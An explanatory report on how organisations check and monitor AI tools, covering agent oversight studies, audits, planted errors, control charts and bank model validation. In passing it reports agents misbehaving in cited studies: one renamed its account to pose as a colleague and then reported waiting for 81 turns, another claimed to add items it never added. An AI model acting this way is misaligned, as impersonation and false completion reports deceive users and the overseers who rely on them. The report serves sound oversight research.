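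A second model can expose errors that only the first makes. One of the 17 software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the same prompt to two AI tools "just to have some more safety", and has more confidence in the result when they agree. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often the tools make the same mistakes, which the interviews could not establish.

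Suppose each of two models omits a decisive fact from 10 files in 100. If these errors are unrelated, both models will omit it from one file in 100 and both will include it in 81. The models therefore agree on 82 files and are both wrong on one of them, or about 1.2%.

If eight of each model's ten failures come from scanned pages that neither can read, both models will be wrong on slightly more than eight files in 100 and right on about 88. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 8.4%, barely lower than the 10% error rate of one model alone. A confusing file or a common misconception can also mislead both models. The traffic-light warnings described earlier and judge models, which score outputs in bulk, have the same weakness.

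Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one summary needs attention. A handler can also ask the second model a narrow question, such as where the plumber's report gives a cause, and then open the page. The model's answer speeds up the search, and reading the page provides the independent check. Asking a second model is a poor way to find omissions, however, because language models detected them little better than chance in the tests by Fox and colleagues.

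### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a handler takes 10 minutes to write a letter without the AI tool and 6 minutes to check the tool's draft, but has to discard one draft in ten and write the letter from scratch. With the tool, each letter takes an average of 7 minutes (6 minutes plus a tenth of 10 minutes), which saves 3 minutes.

More generally, the tool saves time only if:

checking time + (share redone × time by hand) < time by hand

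If a letter takes 10 minutes to write by hand and the handler has to redo one AI draft in ten, the tool saves time only if checking each draft takes less than 9 minutes. If the handler has to redo half the drafts, the limit falls to 5 minutes. A 6-minute check would then bring the average time per letter to 11 minutes, which is longer than writing every letter by hand.

This calculation leaves out the harm from errors that the check misses. If the handler cuts the check to 1 minute and so discards almost nothing, the tool will appear to save nearly 9 minutes per letter, but more wrong letters will go to customers. The formula should therefore use the time needed for a check that can expose the errors that matter. For summaries, such a check can take long. If writing a summary by hand takes 13 minutes, including 10 to read the file, and checking for omissions requires the same 10 minutes of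 reading, the tool saves at most 3 minutes.

Editing is one part of this effort, and the Dartmouth study estimates how much of it AI drafts would need. Seegmiller and colleagues split a clinician's own reply into sentences, looked for matching content in the AI draft, and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. By this measure, they estimate that the best models would reduce edits by 25% to 26%. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences in judgement and style, and a clinician willing to accept a colleague's wording might edit much less.

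Dartmouth reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. The study did not time anyone, though the researchers plan to measure editing time in future work, and clinicians did not use these models for live messages. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks editing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch, and guesses that physicians would have to edit less than 30% for drafts to help substantially.

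Staff can reduce the work of checking by examining some outputs more thoroughly than others. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded what participants thought of these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one found. Targeted checking also depends on knowing where the tool is weak, so staff who check only those areas will overlook new kinds of failure.

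### What happens to review when volume rises

Staff who have time for a check at first can run out of time for it if the tool increases the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts it.

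The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company turned to automated review, and human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
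| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A manager who counted approvals would have thought reviewers were doing more work.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers did not open unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss many defects, and somebody has to notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it. So although the study shows that people looked at less of the work, it can't show how many more errors they missed. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

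Public code shows a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review. The rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A minority of very active accounts may therefore have a large effect on the overall figures, so a deployer would do well to check review rates by team and user.

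### Tools that act in many steps

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching websites, editing files or filling in forms. The final result may not show a wrong action taken along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A user who read only the last report would have learned that the task was unfinished, but not that the agent had renamed an account and never changed it back.

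Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The language model Claude annotated the runs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, someone reading the record partway through a run might often have had enough evidence to stop it.

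The final answer may not come from an agent. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs of one system and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which failures of AI-run research were often hard to detect from the finished papers. Auditing was much more effective with the full record of steps and the code. But these records are long, and people tend not to read them.

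The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the result. Many then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. When they worked in an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

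Reading an agent's plan is not an independent check on its work, because the plan looks the same whether or not the agent followed it. A test is an independent check if it captures what the user needs, but not if the agent based the test on its own misunderstanding. The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly with employees of one company who gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who delegate longer tasks may find it harder to rely on these checks without watching the agent work.

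*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could inspect its plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. Many participants concentrated on the final answer, or looked deeper only if something seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

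The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants could still consult the full record while judging whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
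| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the sequence of steps can be sensible even when one of them was done badly. The list directs attention to the requirements the answer must meet and to choices the user never made, such as whether the family qualifies for residents' prices. But the comparison is weak evidence for any one display, because each was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers.

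In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the supporting evidence. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but this gain in speed is uncertain because there were so few participants. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident on average with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6).

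The green ticks beside requirements marked complete may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported completing it. Participants also tended to check parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and miss errors elsewhere. Someone still has to compare the agent's account with the evidence, though a display can help them find that evidence.

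In the first study, a participant ordering a pizza and side dishes read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. An insurer whose agent updates claims and emails customers would face the same problem, so handlers should check the claim record and the sent email instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished.

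Staff have to check an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. Many agents can pause and ask for approval, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which users who receive many requests stop paying attention to them. The insurer could reserve these requests for payments and other irreversible steps, and show the handler the relevant page of the file with each request.

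## Measuring the error rate from audits and pooled reports

An insurer cannot tell from checks on single outputs whether its tool is getting worse. As the earlier example showed, one handler can hardly notice a doubled error rate even by recognising every wrong summary. If handlers catch only a third, as the physicians in the patient-message experiment did, each finds 1.3 of the four wrong summaries in an average week. If a change to the model doubles the error rate to 4%, that average rises to 2.7. A handler would still find one error or none in about a quarter of weeks at the new rate, and would find three or more in about one week in seven at the old rate. Even a handler who knew the old average and kept a careful tally would need six or seven weeks to be fairly sure of the change.

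For the whole office, the weekly count rises from about 27 to about 53. At the old rate, it would fall between 17 and 37 in roughly 95% of weeks, so a count of 53 would stand out in the first week. The insurer can get the weekly count with only a shared log of wrong summaries and one person to add up the entries.

### What a change in the count can mean

The number of reports depends on the staff as well as the tool:

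reports = outputs × error rate × share of errors that staff catch and report

With 4,000 summaries a week, quite different situations produce the same count.

| Situation | Error rate | Share caught and reported | Reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | One third | 27 |
| Tool gets worse, staff check less | 4% | One sixth | 27 |
| Staff check less | 2% | One sixth | 13 |
| Tool improves | 1% | One third | 13 |
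| Staff check more | 2% | Two thirds | 53 |

The number of reports can change for reasons other than the tool's error rate. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, human review became thinner as the volume of work rose. A deployer in that position could see fewer reports while errors increased. Reports may also fall because staff have stopped filing them, or rise because a training course has reminded staff to look for errors.

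The insurer could ask handlers to log how many summaries they compared with the file, and divide the number of errors they reported by that total. This helps, but handlers choose which summaries to check and will probably choose the ones that look odd, so the error rate among those is likely to be higher than the tool's overall rate. Pooled reports take little effort and provide early warning and good examples, but the insurer needs another method to separate the tool's errors from the handlers' misses.

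### Blind audits

In a blind audit, someone redoes a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output, then compares the two results. The insurer would draw its sample from all 4,000 summaries, including those that nobody questioned. The auditor, a senior handler, would list the decisive facts in each file before opening the AI summary, then check the summary against both the list and the file. A second person would settle any dispute about whether a difference is material.

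Hiding the summary protects the auditor from automation bias, and the result doesn't depend on how carefully the other handlers have been working. Auditors still make mistakes, and if they find only 90% of the errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.8%. This matters little to someone watching for the rate to double, provided the auditors are equally careful in each audit.

The size of the sample depends on the change the insurer wants to detect. Suppose it knows that the normal error rate is 2%, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. The usual approximation gives:

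n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 390 summaries, the auditors should find about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The insurer would raise the alarm if they found 13 or more. Reading 390 files at ten minutes each takes 65 hours, about 2% of the office's working time over four weeks.

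Smaller changes take many more cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 cases, while a rise to 6% takes only about 120 by the same formula. The second figure is rough because the approximation needs at least five expected errors, and 120 cases at a 2% error rate would contain only two or three. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the five-error minimum.

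Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing a tool against a fixed minimum standard and testing whether it has become worse than it was before deployment. The calculation above is for a fixed standard. To detect the same doubling by comparing two audits, the insurer needs about 900 cases in each, because both results are uncertain. The 300 summaries that its senior handlers checked before launch are a weak baseline, because six errors among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Deployers often leave out such ranges. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops called the measurement of uncertainty "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

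A random sample also contains few cases from small groups. Only about 20 of the 390 summaries would come from files with translated documents, where the tool's error rate is 20%. The insurer could instead audit 100 of those summaries and 290 others. If the auditors find 20 errors in the translated group and 3 in the rest, the insurer weights each group's error rate by its share of the work (5% and 95%) and gets an overall rate of about 2%. Dividing 23 errors by 390 summaries would give 5.9%, nearly three times the weighted rate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops this approach for tools whose errors are so rare that plain random sampling wastes most of the auditors' effort.

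*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes large-scale audits of human decisions in the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Each month, state administrators draw a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find errors that the file doesn't show, such as those caused by income from an undisclosed job. A payment counts as an error if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). The Department of Agriculture then estimates each state's payment error rate, adding overpayments and underpayments together so that they don't cancel out.

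The auditors work from the original file and probably see the first decision, so these audits are not strictly blind. State auditors also have an incentive to find fewer errors, because from October 2027 states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The insurer would create a smaller version of this problem if it let the manager who bought the tool run the audit.

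Experienced staff in some states also check cases before payment. In one state, they spent under five minutes per case checking for errors in income. These reviews can correct many errors with little staff time because states target the cases most likely to be wrong. This targeting also makes the results a poor guide to the overall error rate, so a deployer that does targeted checks still needs a separate random sample.

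### Planted errors

An audit gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that handlers catch. If the auditors find eight wrong summaries and handlers had already caught three of them, the catch rate is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%. The insurer can get a more precise estimate by deliberately adding errors to some summaries and recording how many handlers notice. If they notice 33 out of 100, the interval is about 24% to 43%.

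The insurer can then correct its pooled count. Twenty-seven reports at a catch rate of 33% imply about 80 wrong summaries. If the reports stay at 27 but the catch rate falls to 17%, the tool is producing about 160. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the estimate of 80 could be anything from about 63 to 112. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

Airports have long used this method, which they call threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that bombs and guns are so rare in real baggage that screeners would otherwise get little feedback. The system adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system planted it. If so, the screener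 inspects the bag again without the planted image.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for these systems. Under the January 2020 version, screeners could not be given any sign that a planted image was coming, but had to receive a message afterwards, even if they had missed the image. The system had to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. If it used ready-made images of whole bags, it also had to make it unlikely that a screener would see the same one twice within a year. The Commission has since amended the regulation, which is still in force.

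Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how many planted images an airport needs to tell good screeners from poor ones. They analysed about 1.2 million such images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. On average, it took 125 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. It took 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend if the results have consequences for individuals. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six, probably because most screeners were by then finding nearly all the images and their scores differed little.

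Screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79% of the items in those tests, a lower share than of planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and some may have become familiar. If planted errors in summaries also look artificial or familiar, the insurer will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate the tool's errors.

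These results suggest using planted errors to assess the office, not individual handlers. If the insurer altered 3% of summaries, it would have 120 results from the office in a week. Collecting 214 for one handler would take about 36 weeks, and a handler's habits could change a lot in that time.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T among similar shapes. They found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was much more common, and gave feedback on each. The benefit was similar whether the added displays came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the task, with a T in every one. In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the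 benefit was larger for whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. This fits Epping and colleagues' finding that labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when the feedback images contained more of them.

Planting errors to measure the catch rate can also raise it. If an insurer plants only wrong dates, its handlers may get better at finding those, and it may then wrongly assume they're equally good at noticing a missing exclusion. It would do better to plant the kinds of error its audits find, including omissions. If it stops planting errors, it should expect the catch rate to fall below the last figure it measured.

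The insurer has to make sure no planted error affects a customer. Its software should reveal the alteration and restore the original summary before the handler can save a decision, and should leave no altered copy in the file. Some workplaces can't guarantee this. A false allergy in a live patient record could cause harm before anyone removed it. A hospital should therefore use copies of old cases in a separate exercise, even though staff will probably be more alert than usual.

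Staff should also know that their employer plants errors and why, though not when. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues knew that the airport monitored them this way. Secret tests might measure ordinary vigilance more accurately, but handlers who discovered them would have good reason to distrust the insurer, and perhaps to be less open about their own mistakes.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

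If two people independently review the same summaries, staff can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch a second time.

Suppose Anna finds 12 errors in a batch of summaries and Ben finds 10, with 6 in common. Anna found 6 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20:

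total ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain undiscovered. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that Anna is equally likely to have found an error whether or not Ben found it. This assumption fails if reviewers discuss their work or if some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose the batch also contains 15 omissions too subtle for either Anna or Ben to notice. Their counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 35. The method can estimate how many detectable errors both reviewers missed, but not how many errors neither can detect.

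A milder version of this problem is hard to avoid, because some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate too low. The insurer should therefore usually treat 20 as a minimum. But if Anna concentrates on dates and Ben on exclusions, their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. False reports of errors also make the estimate too high, so someone should confirm each error before including it in the calculation.

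### Control charts and cumulative sums

An insurer that repeats its audit every month will eventually get a false alarm. If each audit has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A control chart helps manage this problem by plotting the same measurement at regular intervals against a limit that the organisation chose in advance.

Suppose the insurer audits 100 randomly chosen summaries a week. At an error rate of 2%, it would find an average of two errors a week, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, here 6.2, so seven or more errors in one week trigger an investigation. This would produce a false alarm about once in five years. But if the error rate doubled, the chart would take an average of nine weeks to reveal it, because most weeks would still have fewer than seven errors.

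Lowering the limit to five errors cuts the average delay to under three weeks but produces a false alarm about every 20 weeks. The trade-off is poor because the chart uses each week's count separately, so a run of slightly bad weeks does not trigger an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence over time. The insurer picks a reference value, here three, between the acceptable average (two errors a week) and the average it wants to detect (four). Each week, it subtracts three from the number of errors and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the insurer resets it to zero so that a long good period can't hide a later rise in errors. It investigates when the sum reaches five.

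| Week | Errors found | Errors minus 3 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 5 (investigate) |

None of these weeks has more than five errors, so a chart with a limit of six or seven would have shown nothing unusual. The next table compares the rules.

| Rule for investigating | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the error rate doubles |
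|---|---|---|
| 5 or more errors in a week | 20 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 or more errors in a week | 65 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 7 or more errors in a week | 245 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Running sum of 5 or more | 205 weeks | 5 weeks |

The running sum detects a doubling of the error rate about as fast as the six-error limit, with a third as many false alarms. To choose between rules, the insurer has to weigh the time spent investigating false alarms against the errors that accumulate before a real failure is detected. At the doubled rate the tool produces 80 extra wrong summaries a week, or about 400 over a five-week delay and about 750 over a nine-week delay. If a false alarm takes only a day or two to investigate, a more sensitive rule may well be worth using.

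These figures assume that the normal error rate is 2% and that errors occur independently. If a hospital introduces a new form that the tool misreads, the insurer may get a dozen similar errors in one week. The chart will probably trigger an investigation, and the right response is to deal with that form rather than conclude that the tool has become worse at everything. The insurer could also chart its pooled reports, which would take almost no effort, but a change in how carefully staff check would also move the line.

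### Monitoring with few checked cases

Auditing 100 files a week takes about 17 hours of reading, and a small deployer may be unable to spare that time. Much recent research is on detecting changes with fewer cases that have a known right answer, which statisticians call labelled cases.

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual reviews with tests with stated chances of a false alarm and of a missed change. They cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They propose separate tests for changes in the incoming cases and changes in the tool's performance.

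Software can detect some changes in the incoming cases without any labels, such as a rise in the share of files with translated documents from 5% to 15%. Banks use a measure called the population stability index for such comparisons. If the tool still gets 20% of the summaries of those files wrong and 1% of the others, its overall error rate will have risen from 2% to almost 4%. But the insurer can work that out only because earlier audits measured the rate in each group. If the vendor changes the model while the files stay the same, a test of the incoming files won't detect the change. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that methods for detecting shifts without labels can flag a possible loss of performance but can't measure its size.

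Another approach combines many cheap labels from a model with a few from people. A language model acting as a judge could mark every summary as right or wrong. Suppose it marks 5% of the week's summaries as wrong. Auditors check a random 100 of them and find three errors, but the judge had marked six of those 100 as wrong. The judge's error rate for the sample was three percentage points too high, so the insurer subtracts three points from 5% and estimates an error rate of 2%.

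This correction works even with a poor judge, because the auditors' sample measures how far off the judge is, but such a judge adds little to what the auditors could have found alone. Language models are poor at detecting omissions, so a judge may help least with these errors, which handlers may also find hard to see.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a continuous monitor. It limits the chance of a false alarm, however long it runs, without assuming that the judge is accurate. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true answer and 15 with answers from another model. The researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level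 at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while a version that used only the true answers did so at about step 530. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports faster detection than with labelled data alone.

The gain in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was modest, with a delay of 220 steps instead of 250. Stronger judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. By default, the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Many deployers would find that too high, but a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

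The monitor also tracks the average error since deployment, which makes it slow to respond to late changes. If the insurer's tool had a 2% error rate for 50 weeks and then 4%, the average would take another 50 weeks to reach 3%. A cumulative sum avoids this problem because it returns to zero during good periods.

There is little evidence that these methods work on tasks like summarising claims. The benchmark questions had known answers, but people can disagree about whether a summary omits something material. Dolin and colleagues limit their framework to predictive models and say it does not yet cover problems such as the variable outputs of language models.

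A judge can also change when its provider updates it. The share of summaries it marks as wrong may then rise even though the summariser is no worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the summariser. The insurer can check for this by having the judge rescore the same batch of old summaries each month. Because the summaries stay the same, a clear shift in their scores must come from the judge.

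## Validation and monitoring in bank model risk management

An organisation can use audits and control charts to detect when a tool starts making more errors. It must still decide whether the tool suits the job and who may change or withdraw it. Banks have dealt with these questions for longer than most deployers, because a bank that misjudges which borrowers will default can lose a lot of money before anyone notices.

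The three main US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued joint guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The guidance describes what the agencies regard as sound practice but gives no figures on how many failing models banks have caught this way, so it is better evidence of how experienced organisations work than of how well their methods perform.

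### Models, model risk and materiality

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes a program that estimates a customer's chance of default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up the customer's monthly bills or software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The insurer's summariser is also excluded because it produces text, not quantitative estimates.

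Model risk is the potential for financial harm from models, often through decisions that people base on their outputs. Even an accurate model can pose a high risk if staff misuse it, for example by applying a model for personal loans to restaurant loans. The agencies' examples of harm are mostly losses, misstated accounts and bad decisions at the bank. Other deployers may need a broader definition that includes harm to customers. For example, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the customer complains.

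Materiality determines how much scrutiny a model deserves, and it depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to manage financial risk or meet regulations generally count as riskier. A model that predicts defaults on $200 million of loans would be material at many banks. A model that predicts how many people will visit a branch on Friday probably would not be, and the bank might only list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

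The agencies also expect "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot persuade anyone to fix it has not provided effective challenge. At the insurer, a senior handler who audits summaries has the expertise, but also needs independence and a way to have the tool restricted or switched off.

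### Conceptual soundness

Validation in SR 26-2 has three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To see how they work, suppose a bank makes 20,000 personal loans a year. Its model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within 12 months and places the applicant in one of four risk bands, from A (1%) to D (20%). The bank charges higher interest in the riskier bands.

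To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, as well as its developers' judgements and tests. In this example, they find that every loan in the training data came from the bank's own branches. The bank now plans to accept applications through brokers, who may send it people whom other lenders have turned down. The model was not trained on such applicants, and validators can identify this weakness before any borrower defaults.

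The developers should already have tested the model on loans they kept out of its training data, which is called out-of-sample testing. Out-of-time testing uses loans from a different period, usually a later one. If the training loans date from 2018 to 2021, a test on loans from 2023 shows how the model performs when interest rates are much higher. A model can pass an out-of-sample test on loans from its training years and still do badly on later ones.

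Validators cannot usefully evaluate the theory behind some models, because a machine-learning program found the patterns in the data by itself. As one alternative, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which show how inputs affect the estimate. Such a measure might show that the estimated risk falls once an applicant has missed more than four payments. A likely explanation is that staff used to approve such applicants only when they had a wealthy guarantor, and most of those loans were repaid. The pattern is real in the old data, but a bank that relied on it would underestimate the risk for applicants without a guarantor.

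The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they describe it as sound practice to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

### Outcomes analysis and back-testing

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. One common form is back-testing, in which the bank counts how many of its past predictions came true. The table shows invented results for the 20,000 loans after a year.

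| Risk band | Predicted default rate | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 98 |
| B | 3% | 6,000 | 180 | 176 |
| C | 8% | 3,000 | 240 | 315 |
| D | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 131 |
| All | 3.6% | 20,000 | 720 | 720 |

The model predicted the total number of defaults exactly, but it is still failing. Band C had 75 more defaults than predicted and band D had 69 fewer. These errors and the small ones in bands A and B cancel out in the total. If each default costs $6,000, the bank lost $450,000 in band C that its interest rates did not allow for. It also overcharged many borrowers in band D.

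Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If borrowers defaulted independently, band C would have between about 211 and 269 defaults in 95% of years. Real results vary more, because a recession or the closure of a large employer can cause many borrowers to default together. A bank should therefore compare bands and regions before blaming the model. A general downturn would not explain why band D did better than expected.

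The model also still ranks borrowers in the right order, since 10.5% defaulted in band C and 13.1% in band D. A measure of ranking, such as the area under the curve that researchers used for the hospital sepsis tool, could therefore look good, and it would stay the same if the model doubled every estimate. A bank that uses the estimates to set prices has to check them against actual default rates as well as checking the ranking.

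Back-testing takes a year for 12-month predictions, and it leaves out the applicants whom the bank refused.

### Comparison with a rival model

A bank can get some information sooner by comparing its model with another, which bankers call benchmarking. Suppose the validators build a simple model that uses only income, missed payments and the number of recent credit applications. The main model does not use the number of applications. The two models roughly agree on most loans, but the simple model puts 300 of the main model's band B borrowers in band D.

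The validators can see this disagreement on the day of the application. They cannot yet tell which model is right, but they can read some of the 300 files and find that these people had applied to several lenders within a few weeks. A year later, 45 of the 300 have defaulted. The main model predicted 9 and the rival 60, so the rival was closer.

The back-test did not reveal this problem, because band B as a whole had almost exactly the predicted number of defaults. Agreement between the two models would have been weaker evidence, as it is with two language models, because both might rely on the same inflated income figures. SR 26-2 covers this under aggregate risk, which includes the risk that several models depend on the same data or assumptions.

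### Thresholds and what follows a breach

A bank needs to decide in advance how large an error calls for action, because people can always find a reason to wait for another quarter's results. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies refer to thresholds that a bank has set for itself, but they don't prescribe numbers. Suppose this bank investigates any band in which defaults exceed the prediction by 15%, and restricts the model's use if they exceed it by 25%. Defaults in band C are 31% above the prediction, so the bank would restrict the model's use.

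The investigation starts by dividing the band into smaller groups:

| Band C loans | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| From branches | 2,000 | 160 | 160 |
| From brokers | 1,000 | 80 | 155 |

The weakness the validators found in the training data has caused the losses. The guidance mentions several possible responses to poor performance. An overlay adjusts the model's output, and the bank can apply one immediately by treating band C broker loans as having a 15.5% risk. Recalibration changes how the model converts its scores into probabilities. Redevelopment means building a new version, here with broker loans in the training data.

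The wrong correction can create new errors. If the bank raised band C's predicted default rate from 8% to 10.5%, the total would match the past year's defaults, but the bank would overcharge branch customers and still undercharge those from brokers. The bank should also set a date to review the overlay, because a temporary correction can otherwise stay in place after the customers or the model have changed.

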